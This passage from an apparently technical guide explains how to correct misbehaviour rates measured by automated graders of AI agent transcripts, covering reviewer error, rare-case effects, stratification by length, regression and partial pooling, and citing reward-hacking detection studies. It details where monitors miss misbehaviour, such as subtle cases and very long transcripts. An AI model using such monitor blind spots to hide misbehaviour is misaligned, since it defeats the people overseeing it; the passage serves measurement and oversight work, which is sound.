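The trusted labels in the examples so far have been correct, but even a small share of wrong labels can make the correction fail. MALT includes 8,229 runs that METR presumed benign and did not review, and METR estimates that 6% of those labels, or about 490, are wrong. A perfect grader would flag the mislabelled runs, and because these would count as false positives, its specificity would appear to be 0.94. With that specificity, the company's corrected rate would be negative. METR tested its monitors only on runs that people had reviewed.

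Human review also makes mistakes, and a sensitivity measured against fallible labels describes agreement with the reviewer. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give a correction for reviewers whose error rates are known. Write Se_H and Sp_H for the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity, and J_H for Se_H + Sp_H − 1. In a random sample of runs, let r be the share that the reviewer labels as cases, a the share that both the reviewer and the grader flag, and b the share that only the grader flags. The grader can flag a true case or a clean run, and the reviewer may be right or wrong about either, so

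a = Se_H · Se·θ + (1 − Sp_H) · (1 − Sp)(1 − θ)

b = (1 − Se_H) · Se·θ + Sp_H · (1 − Sp)(1 − θ)

Solving the two equations for Se·θ, and applying the Rogan–Gladen correction to the reviewer's own labels to get θ, gives

Se·θ = [Sp_H · a − (1 − Sp_H) · b] / J_H

θ = (r + Sp_H − 1) / J_H

Dividing the first result by the second gives the grader's sensitivity.

Suppose reviewers label 2,000 random long runs, 100 of which contain misbehaviour. They recognise 90 of these cases but also wrongly label 19 clean runs as misbehaviour. The grader flags 27 of the 90 cases, 3 of the 10 that the reviewers missed, and none of the clean runs. Measured against the reviewers' labels, its sensitivity is 27/109, or 0.25. The correction restores the true figure of 30/100, or 0.30.

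The correction requires the reviewer's and the grader's errors to be independent once the true label is known. Among true cases, for example, the reviewer must be as likely to recognise the ones the grader missed as the ones it flagged. This is doubtful for subtle misbehaviour. Take the earlier mixture of long cases, here 25 obvious and 75 subtle. The grader catches 90% of the obvious cases and 10% of the subtle ones. The reviewers recognise all the obvious cases and a third of the subtle ones, and this time they raise no false alarms. The grader flagged 25 of the 50 cases they found, so its measured sensitivity is 0.50, while its true sensitivity across all 100 cases is 0.30.

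The correction leaves that 0.50 unchanged. If reviewers miss cases but never label clean runs as cases, the correction assumes that the missed cases are like the ones they found. Here the missed cases are much subtler, so dividing the 1.5% of long runs that the grader flagged by 0.50 gives a rate of 3% when the true rate is 5%.

Reviewers are less likely to share the grader's blind spots if they have evidence that the grader lacks. *BenchShield* (2026), a study of reward hacking in agent tests, based its labels on the transcript, the scoring program's source code, the outcome record and the task configuration. A language model given only the task description, the transcript and the reported result missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs. A human reviewer with the same information might read the transcripts better, but would still lack the evidence that settled the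 labels.

The correction also requires estimates of the reviewers' sensitivity (Se_H) and specificity (Sp_H). Choi and colleagues suggest estimating them on a smaller set of cases with adjudicated labels. Uncertainty in these estimates adds to the uncertainty in the corrected rate. If the reviewers' reliability is unknown, one label per run is generally not enough to determine the true rate. Planted cases can provide an estimate of Se_H, but only if reviewers see them under normal working conditions.

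### Reviewers miss more when misbehaviour is rare

People miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment that first showed this, in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of displays containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found a similar gap among radiologists. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's routine screening, where only about 1% of mammograms showed cancer, even counting the added ones. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session and missed 12% of the cancers. All six spotted seven of the 15 cancers missed in routine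 screening. The move from clinic to laboratory could explain some of the difference, but laboratory experiments that change only how rare the targets are show the same pattern.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, so they missed more targets and usually raised fewer false alarms. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The shift towards needing more evidence was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Smaller studies reported larger effects, so publication bias may have inflated the average. Expertise did not reliably reduce the effect, which *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes as stubborn.

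A calibration set full of cases will therefore make a human grader look too sensitive. With the radiologists' miss rates, sensitivity would be 0.88 in a set where half the runs were cases and 0.70 in ordinary work. Using 0.88 to correct the rate found in ordinary work would give about 80% of the true rate, ignoring false alarms. Lee and colleagues' result that a calibration set can contain any share of cases doesn't hold here, because the share affects the graders' verdicts. The company can instead add planted cases slowly to the reviewers' normal work, which Evans and colleagues suggest as a routine quality check. It should not tell reviewers after each run whether they were right.

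Reviewers may also drift the other way and label too many cases as misbehaviour. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people who sorted items without feedback widened a category as examples of it became rarer. A reviewer who has seen no serious misbehaviour for weeks might start to count minor lapses. Having reviewers regularly reread a written definition with fixed examples should make this less likely.

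A language model that grades each run separately has no information about how rare cases are unless its prompt includes it, but grading several runs together can provide some. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), the share of hacked runs in a cluster strongly affected how well models detected them. A company that grades in batches should therefore calibrate on batches with a realistic share of cases.

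### How many cases to label

To estimate a sensitivity Se to within a margin d with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about

1.96² · Se(1 − Se) / d²

cases. For the company's long runs, a sensitivity near 0.30 and a margin of 0.10 require 81. Since 5% of long runs are cases, it would have to label about 1,600 of them at random, more than half of the 3,000 it has. At half an hour per run, that is about 800 hours of work. A margin of 0.05 would take about 320 cases, more than twice as many as its long runs contain. For short runs, a sensitivity near 0.90 needs only 35 cases for a margin of 0.10, but at a rate of 1% that means labelling 3,500 runs.

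Estimating specificity takes no extra work, because the same 1,600 long runs include about 1,500 clean ones. If the grader flags none of those, its false-alarm rate on long runs is probably below about 0.2%.

After labelling 1,600 random long runs, though, the company hardly needs the grader for this batch. The labels alone put the misbehaviour rate in long runs at 5%, to within about one percentage point. Correcting the grader's count instead, with a sensitivity anywhere from 0.20 to 0.40, gives a range of 3.8% to 7.5%. Calibration is worth the effort if the company can reuse the sensitivity estimate on later batches with the same case mix, or if planted cases can replace most of the natural ones.

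Choi and colleagues found that calibration often fails to save labels even when errors are common. They had eight models judge one another's answers on MMLU-Pro, which made 56 pairs. Calibrating the judge would have taken fewer human labels than estimating accuracy directly from a random sample in only 6 of those pairs. That calculation leaves out the work of finding enough correct and incorrect answers.

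The company can find cases faster by labelling a larger share of the runs that seem likely to contain them, such as those with unusual scores. It then has to record how likely it was to pick each run.

### What to record for each case

| Record | How to fill it in |
|---|---|
| Length | Tokens in the transcript as the grader received it |
| Position | Where the misbehaviour starts and ends, and how far apart the pieces of evidence are |
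| Domain | The same categories that the logs use for all runs |
| Subtlety | Scores for context, outside knowledge and inference, from raters who have not seen the grader's verdict |
| How it was found | Random draw, unusual score, keyword search, complaint, earlier grader (with its version) or planted |
| Probability of selection | The chance that the sampling plan would pick this run for labelling |

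In the example with 108 flagged and 500 unflagged runs, each flagged run has a selection probability of 1 and each unflagged run has one of about 0.05. Each case's weight in the average sensitivity is 1 divided by its selection probability. Planted cases and cases from complaints have no known selection probability, so the company should report the grader's sensitivity on them separately instead of giving them a weight of 1.

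## Correcting the rate separately for each group of transcripts

The company knows the length of every calibration case, so it can measure the grader's sensitivity on short and long cases separately and correct each group's flagged share with its own figure. Each group is a *stratum*, defined by features that are known for every run, and the method has four steps:

1. Divide all the runs into strata.
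2. In each stratum k, measure sensitivity Se_k and specificity Sp_k on calibration runs from that stratum.
3. Correct the stratum's flagged share p_k: θ_k = (p_k + Sp_k − 1) / (Se_k + Sp_k − 1).
4. Average the corrected rates, weighting each by its stratum's share of all runs, w_k: θ = Σ w_k θ_k.

| | Share of runs | Flagged | Sensitivity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 70% | 0.9% | 72/80 = 0.90 | 1% |
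| Long | 30% | 1.5% | 6/20 = 0.30 | 5% |
| All | 100% | 1.08% | | 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 5% = 2.2% |

The same 100 calibration cases and 108 flags gave 1.4% with a single sensitivity. Correcting each group's rate before averaging requires only the number of runs in each group, which is in the logs, whereas averaging the sensitivities first requires the number of cases in each group, which nobody knows. The 80:20 split of the calibration cases no longer biases the result, though it still affects its precision.

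Correcting with the two sensitivities would also have shown that models A and B misbehave equally often, provided the grader has the same error rates on both models at a given length.

### The cost in precision

The company's 2.2% is exactly right only because the grader's catch rates in the calibration cases happened to match its true sensitivities. The grader caught just six of the 20 long calibration cases, which gives a 95% Wilson interval (a standard interval for proportions that works well in small samples) of 15% to 52% for its sensitivity. Dividing 1.5% by each end puts the rate in long runs between 2.9% and 10.3% and the total between 1.6% and 3.8%, even if everything else is known exactly. The same calculation for the single correction gives 1.3% to 1.6%, which is about seven times narrower but excludes the true rate.

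The variance of the total is Σ w_k² Var(θ_k), where each Var(θ_k) comes from the formula for a single correction with that stratum's own numbers. If specificity is known to be 1, the company's standard error is 0.57 percentage points, and the 20 long cases are responsible for 82% of the variance. The company labelled too many short cases. With 20 short cases and 80 long ones, the standard error would be 0.35 points for the same number of labels. The most precise split is proportional to

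w_k θ_k √(Se_k(1 − Se_k)) / J_k

which here means about 91 long cases out of 100. The company would have to estimate these quantities from a pilot, so the exact split matters less than the direction.

Small samples also make the estimate too high on average. If the grader caught 3 of the 20 long cases instead of 6, the estimate for long runs would rise from 5% to 10%, but if it caught 9, the estimate would fall only to 3.3%. If the company repeated the calibration many times with 20 new long cases each time, its estimates would average about 5.8%. With 80 cases each time, they would average about 5.2%.

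Separate corrections are still more accurate here, with a typical error (root mean square) of 0.57 points, compared with about 0.83 points for the single correction, whose error is nearly all bias. With only about eight long cases, the two methods would have been equally accurate. A statistical model that estimates small strata partly from data in neighbouring strata can reduce the random error added by correcting each one separately.

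### False alarms in each stratum

Specificity needs the same care. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 1% of the clean long runs, so its specificity there is 0.99. It then flags 0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 2.45% of long runs. The formula recovers the true 5% if the company uses the right specificity. If the company ignores the false alarms and divides 2.45% by 0.30, it gets 8.2% for long runs and 3.2% overall. The same false-alarm rate on short runs would add only 1.1 points to the short-run rate, because the company divides that rate by 0.90.

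Ruling out such false alarms takes many clean runs in every stratum. Suppose 100 of the company's 500 clean calibration runs are long, and the grader flagged none of them. Its false-alarm rate on long runs could still be as high as 3.6%. It flagged only 1.5% of all long runs, so the calibration results are consistent with all 45 of those flags being false.

For this reason, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a paper on rule-breaking online content, bases the size of its validation sets on the number of clean items. When false alarms are much rarer than flags, it monitors the two error rates instead of routinely applying a correction. The paper also warns that a correction will be wrong if the labelling model makes more errors on content that is riskier or reaches more people.

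If there are few flags, reading them all takes less work. Once reviewers have discarded the false alarms among the 45 flagged long runs, the share of long runs with a confirmed flag estimates θ·Se. Dividing that share by the sensitivity gives an estimate of the true rate without a specificity figure.

### When a stratum has too few labels

In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, four language models recommended films, toys and local businesses, and a language-model judge decided whether each title was in the relevant catalogue. The paper used a stratified correction, which adjusts the rates for each catalogue separately. There was good reason to do this, because the judge's error rate was 2% for films and 22% for toys. For toys, the human labels covered 41 titles missing from the catalogue and 37 that were in it. The four models' rates of missing titles ranged from 49.3%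 to 61.0% before correction and from 44.4% to 65.4% after it. For films, the raw rates were 0.6% to 2.7%, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

The paper attributes the negative rates to its specificity estimate, which rests on three labels. It counts a film in the catalogue as a positive, so specificity measures how well the judge recognises the three missing films. But the paper's error rates suggest that false alarms are also a cause. The judge's only mistake on the 43 labelled films was to reject one of the 40 that were in the catalogue. That is a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, which is higher than three of the four raw rates, so the formula counts everything the judge rejected for those three models as false alarms. The 95% interval for one in 40 runs from 0.4% to 13%, far too wide for correcting rates of 1% or 2%. The paper keeps the uncorrected rates as its main result.

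A stratum with no flags is easier to overlook, because the formula returns zero and the total then treats the whole stratum as free of misbehaviour. *Catching One in Five* points out that a flagged share of zero puts no limit on the true rate without human labels. If the company has measured the grader's sensitivity, it can calculate an upper limit. When a grader with a sensitivity of 0.15 flags none of 300 runs, the true rate could be as high as about 7%.

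If the grader caught every calibration case in a group, its estimated sensitivity for that group is 1 and appears to have no uncertainty. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* had this problem when it corrected the rates for two prompts separately, with 48 labelled answers for each. It drew each error rate from a Beta distribution, a probability distribution for proportions, to allow for misses that didn't appear in the calibration cases. The interval for the difference between the prompts ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points.

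### Correcting only the runs that need it

In *ScopeBench*, Caldwell and colleagues needed to correct only the 1,213 runs in which their script had not already confirmed a violation, and they audited the grader on 100 of those. Let m be the share of all runs in which the script confirmed a violation, and q the share of the remaining runs that the grader flagged. The total violation rate is then

m + (1 − m) · (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

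This is the four-step method with two strata, one of which has a known rate of 100%.

The audit sample contained 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs. The expert confirmed violations in 36 of the flagged runs and found none in the unflagged ones. Counting the 100 runs equally would give a specificity of 50/64, or 0.78. But the grader had flagged only 27% of the 1,213 runs, so false alarms are overrepresented in a sample that is half flagged. Weighting the sample to match the 27% flagged share gives the 0.905 that Caldwell and colleagues used. With 0.78, the corrected rate for Claude Opus 4.8 in this stratum would have been 1% instead of 14.6%.

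The audit pooled all eight models, which causes a problem for at least one, Trinity Large Thinking. The grader flagged 16 of that model's remaining runs, or 9.3%. This is slightly below the pooled false-alarm rate of 9.5%, so the correction reduces the grader's contribution to zero. Yet 72% of the flags in the audit were real, and if that share held for Trinity, 11 or 12 of its 16 flags would be real. The audit covered only 100 runs across the eight models, which is too few per model to tell which calculation is closer.

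Caldwell and colleagues report the script's count and the uncorrected total as their main results. They present the corrected values as a sensitivity analysis, which checks how much the results change under different assumptions. This is sensible when an audit is too small to show whether the grader's errors differ between models.

*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searched police crash reports for documented pregnancies and harm to the fetus, also corrected only one stratum, the reports that a first screening stage had picked out. About 78% of these were real cases. Because real cases are so common in that stratum, the correction is much less sensitive to small errors in specificity than it would be across the whole collection. But it can't recover cases that the first stage dropped.

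### How many strata to use and where to cut

A cut between two strata is useful only if the grader's accuracy differs on the two sides. The best place to cut is where the accuracy changes, and a padding test can help find that point. Cutting the runs into groups of equal size is simpler, but the whole change in accuracy may then fall inside one group.

There are often only enough labels for two or three strata. Three length bands in each of four domains would make 12 strata. Estimating a sensitivity near 0.30 to within 0.10 takes 81 cases, so the company could need about 970 cases across the 12 strata, more than four times as many as its 10,000 runs contain.

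With so few strata, sensitivity will still vary within each one. Suppose the grader catches 45% of the shorter half of the long cases and 15% of the longer half, for an average of 30%. If 15 of the 20 long calibration cases come from the shorter half, the measured sensitivity will be about 37.5%. The company would then estimate the rate in long runs at 4% and the total rate at 1.9%, which is closer to the true rate than 1.4% but still too low.

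Splitting by length again would remove this error but leave very few cases in each half. With ten calibration cases from the longer half, a grader with a sensitivity of 0.15 has about a one in five chance of catching none. The estimated sensitivity would then be zero, and the formula would give no answer. Drawing the calibration runs at random within each stratum is better, because the cases among them will then have the right mix of lengths and subtlety on average. The company can't define strata by subtlety because it doesn't know how subtle the undiscovered cases are.

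The evaluator should fix the boundaries between groups before seeing the corrected rates. In a group where the grader caught 1 of 10 cases, moving the boundary to include one more caught case raises the sensitivity from 0.10 to 0.18 and nearly halves the group's corrected rate. Someone who tries ten boundaries can easily end up choosing the one that gives the total they like best, even without meaning to. The evaluator can safely choose boundaries from the lengths of all the runs, or from labels from a pilot or an earlier batch. If only the current labels are available, the evaluator can use half of them to choose the boundaries and the other half to measure sensitivity.

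### Limiting the error rates when labels are scarce

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to reduce the variance by restricting the error rates to plausible values. They use a small set of items with both human labels and the grader's verdicts, and a large set with verdicts only. For misbehaviour, the small set would contain n₁₁ cases that the grader flagged, n₁₀ cases it missed, n₀₁ clean runs it wrongly flagged and n₀₀ clean runs it left alone. In the large set, the grader flags N₁ runs and leaves N₀ unflagged. The log-likelihood measures how well any choice of θ, Se and Sp fits these counts:

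n₁₁ log(θ·Se) + n₁₀ log(θ(1 − Se)) + n₀₁ log((1 − θ)(1 − Sp)) + n₀₀ log((1 − θ)Sp) + N₁ log p + N₀ log(1 − p)

Here p = θ·Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp) is the expected share of transcripts flagged. The ordinary maximum likelihood estimates of θ, Se and Sp are the values that maximize the sum above.

Shen and colleagues restrict sensitivity and specificity to ranges calculated from the small set. Each range is the middle 75% of a Beta distribution, calculated by treating every value as equally likely before seeing the labels. For 6 catches out of 20, the limits on sensitivity would be about 0.21 and 0.43. This prevents extreme estimates, but it adds bias when the true value is outside the limits, which should happen for about a quarter of such intervals. With few labels, the lower variance can outweigh the bias. They prove that, as the data grow, the unrestricted method eventually does better than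 fixing the error rates at slightly wrong values. Their proof doesn't cover limits calculated from the same labels as the estimate.

In the stratified version, they sort the items by the grader's confidence in its verdict and cut them into three groups of equal size. They fit each group separately and average the results by share of items. To divide the human labels among the groups, they convert each verdict into a probability of failure f, which is the confidence if the grader flagged the item and 1 minus the confidence if it didn't. With f̄_k as the average of f in group k, the number of labels for that group is proportional to

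w_k √(f̄_k(1 − f̄_k))

which gives more labels to the groups where the grader seems less certain.

They tested the method on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers, using small models from earlier generations. They compared it with alternatives that included a stratified form of PPI++, a type of prediction-powered inference. Limits alone reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and limits with strata by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. A 30% reduction in mean squared error lowers the typical error by about 16%. When the researchers gave each group the same number of labels, the stratified method kept a clear advantage on unsafe answers but only a small one on toxic comments. In a simulation, three strata were not consistently better than two.

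The company couldn't use this likelihood with its existing calibration set, because the first four terms treat that set as a random sample of all runs. A sixth of the company's calibration runs are cases, so they would count as evidence of a misbehaviour rate near 17%. To use a set like this, the company would have to remove θ and 1 − θ from those four terms, so that the labels are used only to estimate the error rates.

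The method also did badly when failures were very rare. Shen and colleagues simulated a true rate of 1%, with 100 human labels and a grader with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.99, using limits but no strata. The mean squared error was 0.0060, a typical error of 7.7 percentage points. Averaging the 100 human labels alone would have given a typical error of 1 point. The estimates averaged 1.8%, so most of the error probably came from a few that were far off. At this rate, more than a third of samples of 100 contain no failures and so provide no information about sensitivity. At a true rate of 2%, the typical error fell to 1.2 points.

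### Why a confident but blind grader defeats strata based on confidence

An evaluator can record the grader's confidence for every run, but the confidence and the verdict come from the same reading of the transcript. A grader that misses a deviation may therefore report the same confidence for that run as for a clean one. Grouping runs by confidence would then put the missed cases in with the clean runs.

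Suppose the 112 cases that the company's grader missed are all in the most confident third of the runs, and its 108 flags are all in the other two thirds. In the most confident third, the grader flagged nothing and its sensitivity is zero, so the corrected rate is undefined. The correction changes nothing in the other two thirds, because the grader caught every case there. If the company counts the most confident third as having no cases, its overall estimate is 1.08%, the same as with no correction.

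Shen and colleagues' rule for dividing the labels makes the problem harder to discover. If the average f in three equal strata is 0.01, 0.05 and 0.30, the stratum where the grader is most confident receives only 13% of the labels. That is about 38 out of 300, and the chance that they include none of the 112 missed cases is about 27%.

Graders differ in how often they are confident when they are wrong. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured this on RewardBench and JudgeBench, two collections of answers for testing language-model judges. JEV, an inexpensive judge, had a confidence of 0.9 or more in 21% of its errors on RewardBench and 12% on JudgeBench. The figures were 41% and 25% for GPT-6, and 53% and 68% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Flagging verdicts with confidence below 0.9 would therefore catch most of JEV's errors but fewer than half of Gemini's.

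Judges may also report a different confidence score from the one the evaluator asked for. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) asked judges for the probability that an action was unsafe, but many gave a high number when their verdict was "safe". Grouping transcripts by those raw scores would put confident "safe" verdicts in the same group as confident "unsafe" ones.

Even a correctly reported confidence score may carry little information. In the recommender audit, four models' average confidence in their own suggestions stayed between 67 and 86 out of 100, while the share of suggested titles that were in the catalogue ranged from 39% to 99%. Removing the least confident suggestions lowered the rate of titles missing from the catalogue by at most 1.65 points. These models were rating their own work, but a grader's confidence could track accuracy just as poorly.

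The company can check its grader by looking up the confidence scores for the 22 calibration cases the grader missed. If most of those scores are high, the company should define its strata by length or domain, which don't depend on what the grader detected.

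## Modelling sensitivity as a function of transcript features

The company's 100 calibration cases are too few to split into narrow length bands, and the grader's sensitivity still varies within wide ones. A regression model uses all the cases to estimate how sensitivity changes with length, and it can also include other features, such as domain. With four domains, a model with one slope for length and a separate level for each domain requires estimating five numbers, while splitting each domain into three length bands would require estimating 12 sensitivities.

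The saving depends on the assumption that length has the same effect in every domain, which may be false. In Duzan and Stickland's matched test, for example, subtlety greatly reduced detection for everyday choices but hardly at all for coding, so one shared effect would be wrong for both. Adding an interaction term lets the effect differ by domain but requires more data. A rough statistical rule is to have at least ten cases of the rarer outcome for each number the model estimates. By that rule, the 22 calibration cases the company's grader missed are enough to estimate a level and one slope. If an evaluator has only two or three groups and plenty of cases in each, fixed strata are simpler and require fewer assumptions.

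### Fitting a curve to known cases

Logistic regression models the log-odds of a catch, the natural logarithm of the share caught divided by the share missed:

ln[Se / (1 − Se)] = a + b · log₁₀(tokens)

Software finds the values of a and b that make the observed catches and misses most probable. The resulting sensitivity is between 0 and 1 for any values of a and b.

Suppose for simplicity that all the company's short cases have 10,000 tokens and all its long ones have 1 million. The log-odds of detection fall from ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 for short cases to ln(0.30/0.70) = −0.85 for long ones, a drop of 3.04 over two tenfold increases in length, or 1.52 for each. At 100,000 tokens the log-odds are therefore 2.20 − 1.52 = 0.68, which gives a sensitivity of 0.66.

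With 80 short cases and 20 long ones, the 95% interval around that 0.66 runs from about 0.52 to 0.78. The interval assumes the log-odds fall in a straight line, and the company has no cases near 100,000 tokens to test this. A grader that caught 90% of cases up to 500,000 tokens and far fewer beyond that would produce the same two points and the same line. The company should spread its calibration cases over the whole range of lengths.

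Researchers can label any number of long transcripts without biasing the sensitivity curve, because the model estimates the grader's sensitivity at each length regardless of how common that length is. If they choose cases based on the grader's verdict, they still need to weight those cases to avoid verification bias.

### Regression models for medical tests and automated graders

Coughlin and colleagues proposed this use of logistic regression for medical tests in 1992. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* applies their model to cervical smear tests, with features such as age, smoking and whether the woman came from a screening programme or a referral clinic. A single regression covers both kinds of error. With Y = 1 for a case, Y = 0 for a clean run and x for the feature, it is

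log-odds of a flag = β₀ + β₁Y + β₂x + β₃Yx

For clean runs, the log-odds of a flag are β₀ + β₂x, which gives the false-alarm rate. For cases, they are (β₀ + β₁) + (β₂ + β₃)x, which gives the sensitivity. If β₃ is zero, length shifts the log-odds equally for cases and clean runs, as it would with a grader that flags long transcripts more often whether or not they contain misbehaviour.

The company can't fit the part of the model that covers clean runs, because its grader flagged none of the 500 clean runs in the calibration set, so the best-fitting log-odds of a false alarm would be minus infinity. It needs either an upper limit on the false-alarm rate or a prior distribution that rules out extreme values.

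*Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research*, which deals with errors in diagnostic codes, requires patients whose diagnoses were checked to be exchangeable with the rest. For the company, this means calibration cases of a given length must be typical of all cases of that length.

*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides a general framework and open-source software for modelling an automated grader's score, or its choice between two answers, using features of both the grader and the answers. In its example on length, graders choose the better of two answers, and each grader has its own slope for the difference in tokens. All the data are simulated, so the paper demonstrates the method but provides no evidence about real graders. The slope in that example would measure a preference for longer answers rather than sensitivity. To estimate sensitivity, an evaluator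 would have to add the true label and its interaction with length, as in the smear-test model.

Dubois and colleagues mention a common convention that treats effects within about 0.18 of zero on the log-odds scale as negligible. The company's interval for the fall per tenfold increase is 0.92 to 2.12, far outside that range. But the convention is too loose for correcting rates when sensitivity is low. A fall of 0.18 lowers a sensitivity of 0.30 to 0.26, which raises the corrected rate by 14%. It's better to decide how large a change in the corrected rate would matter and derive the threshold from that.

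### Correcting each run

Once the model gives a sensitivity for every length, the company can correct runs one at a time. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* derives the usual formula from the flagged share of a whole set, and the same algebra works for a single run. Let F be 1 if the grader flags the run and 0 if it doesn't, and let FPR(x) be the false-alarm rate for runs with features x, or 1 minus specificity. The expected value of F is Se(x) for a case and FPR(x) for a clean run, so

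E[F | Y, x] = FPR(x) + Y · (Se(x) − FPR(x))

Subtracting FPR(x) and dividing by the difference gives the run's corrected value:

(F − FPR(x)) / (Se(x) − FPR(x))

The expected value of this expression is Y, which is 1 for a case and 0 for a clean run, so the expected value of the average over all runs is the true rate. The denominator is Youden's J for runs with those features. If every run has the same error rates, the average equals the Rogan–Gladen correction. If x only records the stratum, the average equals the stratified version of that correction.

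With no false alarms, each flag counts as 1/Se(x) cases:

| Tokens | Sensitivity | Cases that one flag counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| 30,000 | 0.81 | 1.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| 300,000 | 0.49 | 2.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.30 | 3.3 |

The company's 63 short flags count as 70 cases and its 45 long flags as 150, which gives the correct total of 220. Corrected values are meaningful only when averaged over many runs. For example, if the grader wrongly flagged 1% of clean long runs, each flagged long run would count as 3.41 cases and each unflagged one as −0.03.

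The average is unbiased if the grader's error depends only on the true label and the features in the model, and if the model has the right values for Se(x) and FPR(x). It stays unbiased when the error also depends on something outside the model, such as subtlety, as long as the mix of cases at each length is the same as in calibration.

An evaluator may want to give serious runs more weight, for instance by the number of customers affected. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* gives every item its own error rates and shows that, when items are weighted by views, the error rates in the correction need the same weighting. Correcting each run separately makes this possible, because the evaluator can multiply each corrected value by the number of customers affected before averaging.

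### Why long runs dominate the variance

If p(x) is the chance that the grader flags a run with features x, the variance of that run's corrected value is

p(x)(1 − p(x)) / J(x)²

This is 0.011 for a short run and 0.164 for a long one. Long runs make up 30% of the company's runs but contribute 86% of the variance from the flags. Uncertainty in the sensitivity adds to this variance and is also largest for long runs. To include both, the company can resample its calibration cases and its 10,000 runs many times, refitting the curve and recalculating the corrected rate each time.

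At a sensitivity of 0.05, a single flag would count as 20 cases and add 0.2 percentage points to the rate for all 10,000 runs. An evaluator can limit this by treating any sensitivity below, say, 0.15 as 0.15. This makes the estimate steadier but too low, so the evaluator should report it with and without the limit.

### Partial pooling across thin groups

Because length is a number, cases at one length help to estimate sensitivity at another. Domains have no such order, but a hierarchical model can still share information between them by assuming that each domain's sensitivity, in log-odds, comes from a common normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. *Seroprevalence and test characteristic meta-analysis* explains, for test sites, that a σ near zero gives every group the same sensitivity, while a very large σ means each group is estimated separately. The model estimates σ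 from the data, so its estimates fall between these extremes, which is called partial pooling.

Suppose the grader's sensitivity is around 0.80 in most domains, with a σ of 0.5, so that about two thirds of domains fall between 0.71 and 0.87. The company has only five accounting cases, and the grader caught two of them. The raw sensitivity is 0.40, but the model estimates about 0.73, because five cases are weak evidence against the pattern in other domains. If accounting is an ordinary domain, the pooled estimate keeps an unlucky sample from doubling the company's corrected rate.

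But if the grader really catches only 40% of accounting cases, the company will report 55% of the true rate for that domain. If the grader had been tested on 50 accounting cases and caught 20, the model would estimate a sensitivity of 0.51 and the company would report 79% of the true rate. Partial pooling is therefore least reliable for a small group that differs from the others.

The number of groups matters too, because with few groups the result can depend heavily on the prior. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, reanalysed an antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California, where 50 of 3,330 people tested positive. They had 13 earlier studies of the test's specificity but only three of its sensitivity. The 95% interval for the infection rate was 0% to 16% under a prior that let error rates vary widely between studies,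 and 0.1% to 2.1% under one that kept them closer together. The median was 1.6% under both priors.

Three studies are too few to show how much sensitivity varies between studies, so the prior largely determined the upper limit. A company with three or four domains has the same problem. It should fit the model with several priors and report how much the interval changes.

Pooling may help little when sensitivity differs widely between groups. Dias, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian approach to sharing information on sensitivity*, used data from a study of a blood test that screens for more than 50 kinds of cancer. The test's sensitivity for stage 1 cancers ranged from 0% for thyroid cancer to 100% for cancers of the liver and bile duct. A model that pooled all the cancer types at each stage fitted the data badly. The fit became acceptable when they left out bladder, kidney and thyroid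 cancer, which earlier research suggested would release little tumour DNA into the blood. Even then, the remaining types varied so much that pooling made the estimates only slightly more precise.

Dias and colleagues also tried a mixture model, which estimates the probability that each group belongs with the others and pools it accordingly. The model separated prostate cancer at stages 2 and 3, where there were many cases, but not bladder and kidney cancer, which had too few. Groups with few cases have the greatest need for pooling, but their data are also the least able to show when pooling is a mistake. The company therefore needs outside evidence, such as how well the grader does the tasks itself, to decide which domains to keep apart.

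Their models also required that sensitivity never fall as a cancer advances, which made the estimates more precise. An evaluator could similarly require that a grader's sensitivity never rise with transcript length, but should test this assumption first, because five of the seven monitors in Xu's experiment stayed level or improved as transcripts grew.

### When difficulty ratings explain little

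A feature can predict errors and still leave most of the variation unexplained. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) asked seven open-weight models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, whether proposed answers to 250 reasoning questions agreed with the true answers. Each model gave ten verdicts per question under each of three prompts, for a total of 52,500. In one prompt, they also asked the model to rate the difficulty of its task from 1 to 5.

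The ratings correlated only weakly with actual error, at 0.18 to 0.31 depending on the model. Zhang and Martinez then measured how much of the excess variance the ratings explained. Excess variance is the variation between questions beyond what chance would produce in ten independent verdicts. The ratings explained between 0% and 35% of it, and less than 15% for four of the six models where the comparison was possible. Part of the problem was that the models rated almost every question as easy, and one put all 250 questions in the two lowest levels.

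The judges were fairly small and checked answers rather than agent transcripts, so these percentages may not apply to the company's grader. Transcript length, or difficulty measured by having models attempt the task, could explain more than a model's own rating of difficulty. But a clear slope for length doesn't show that the sensitivity model has captured most of what makes a case hard to catch.

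### Asking the same grader again

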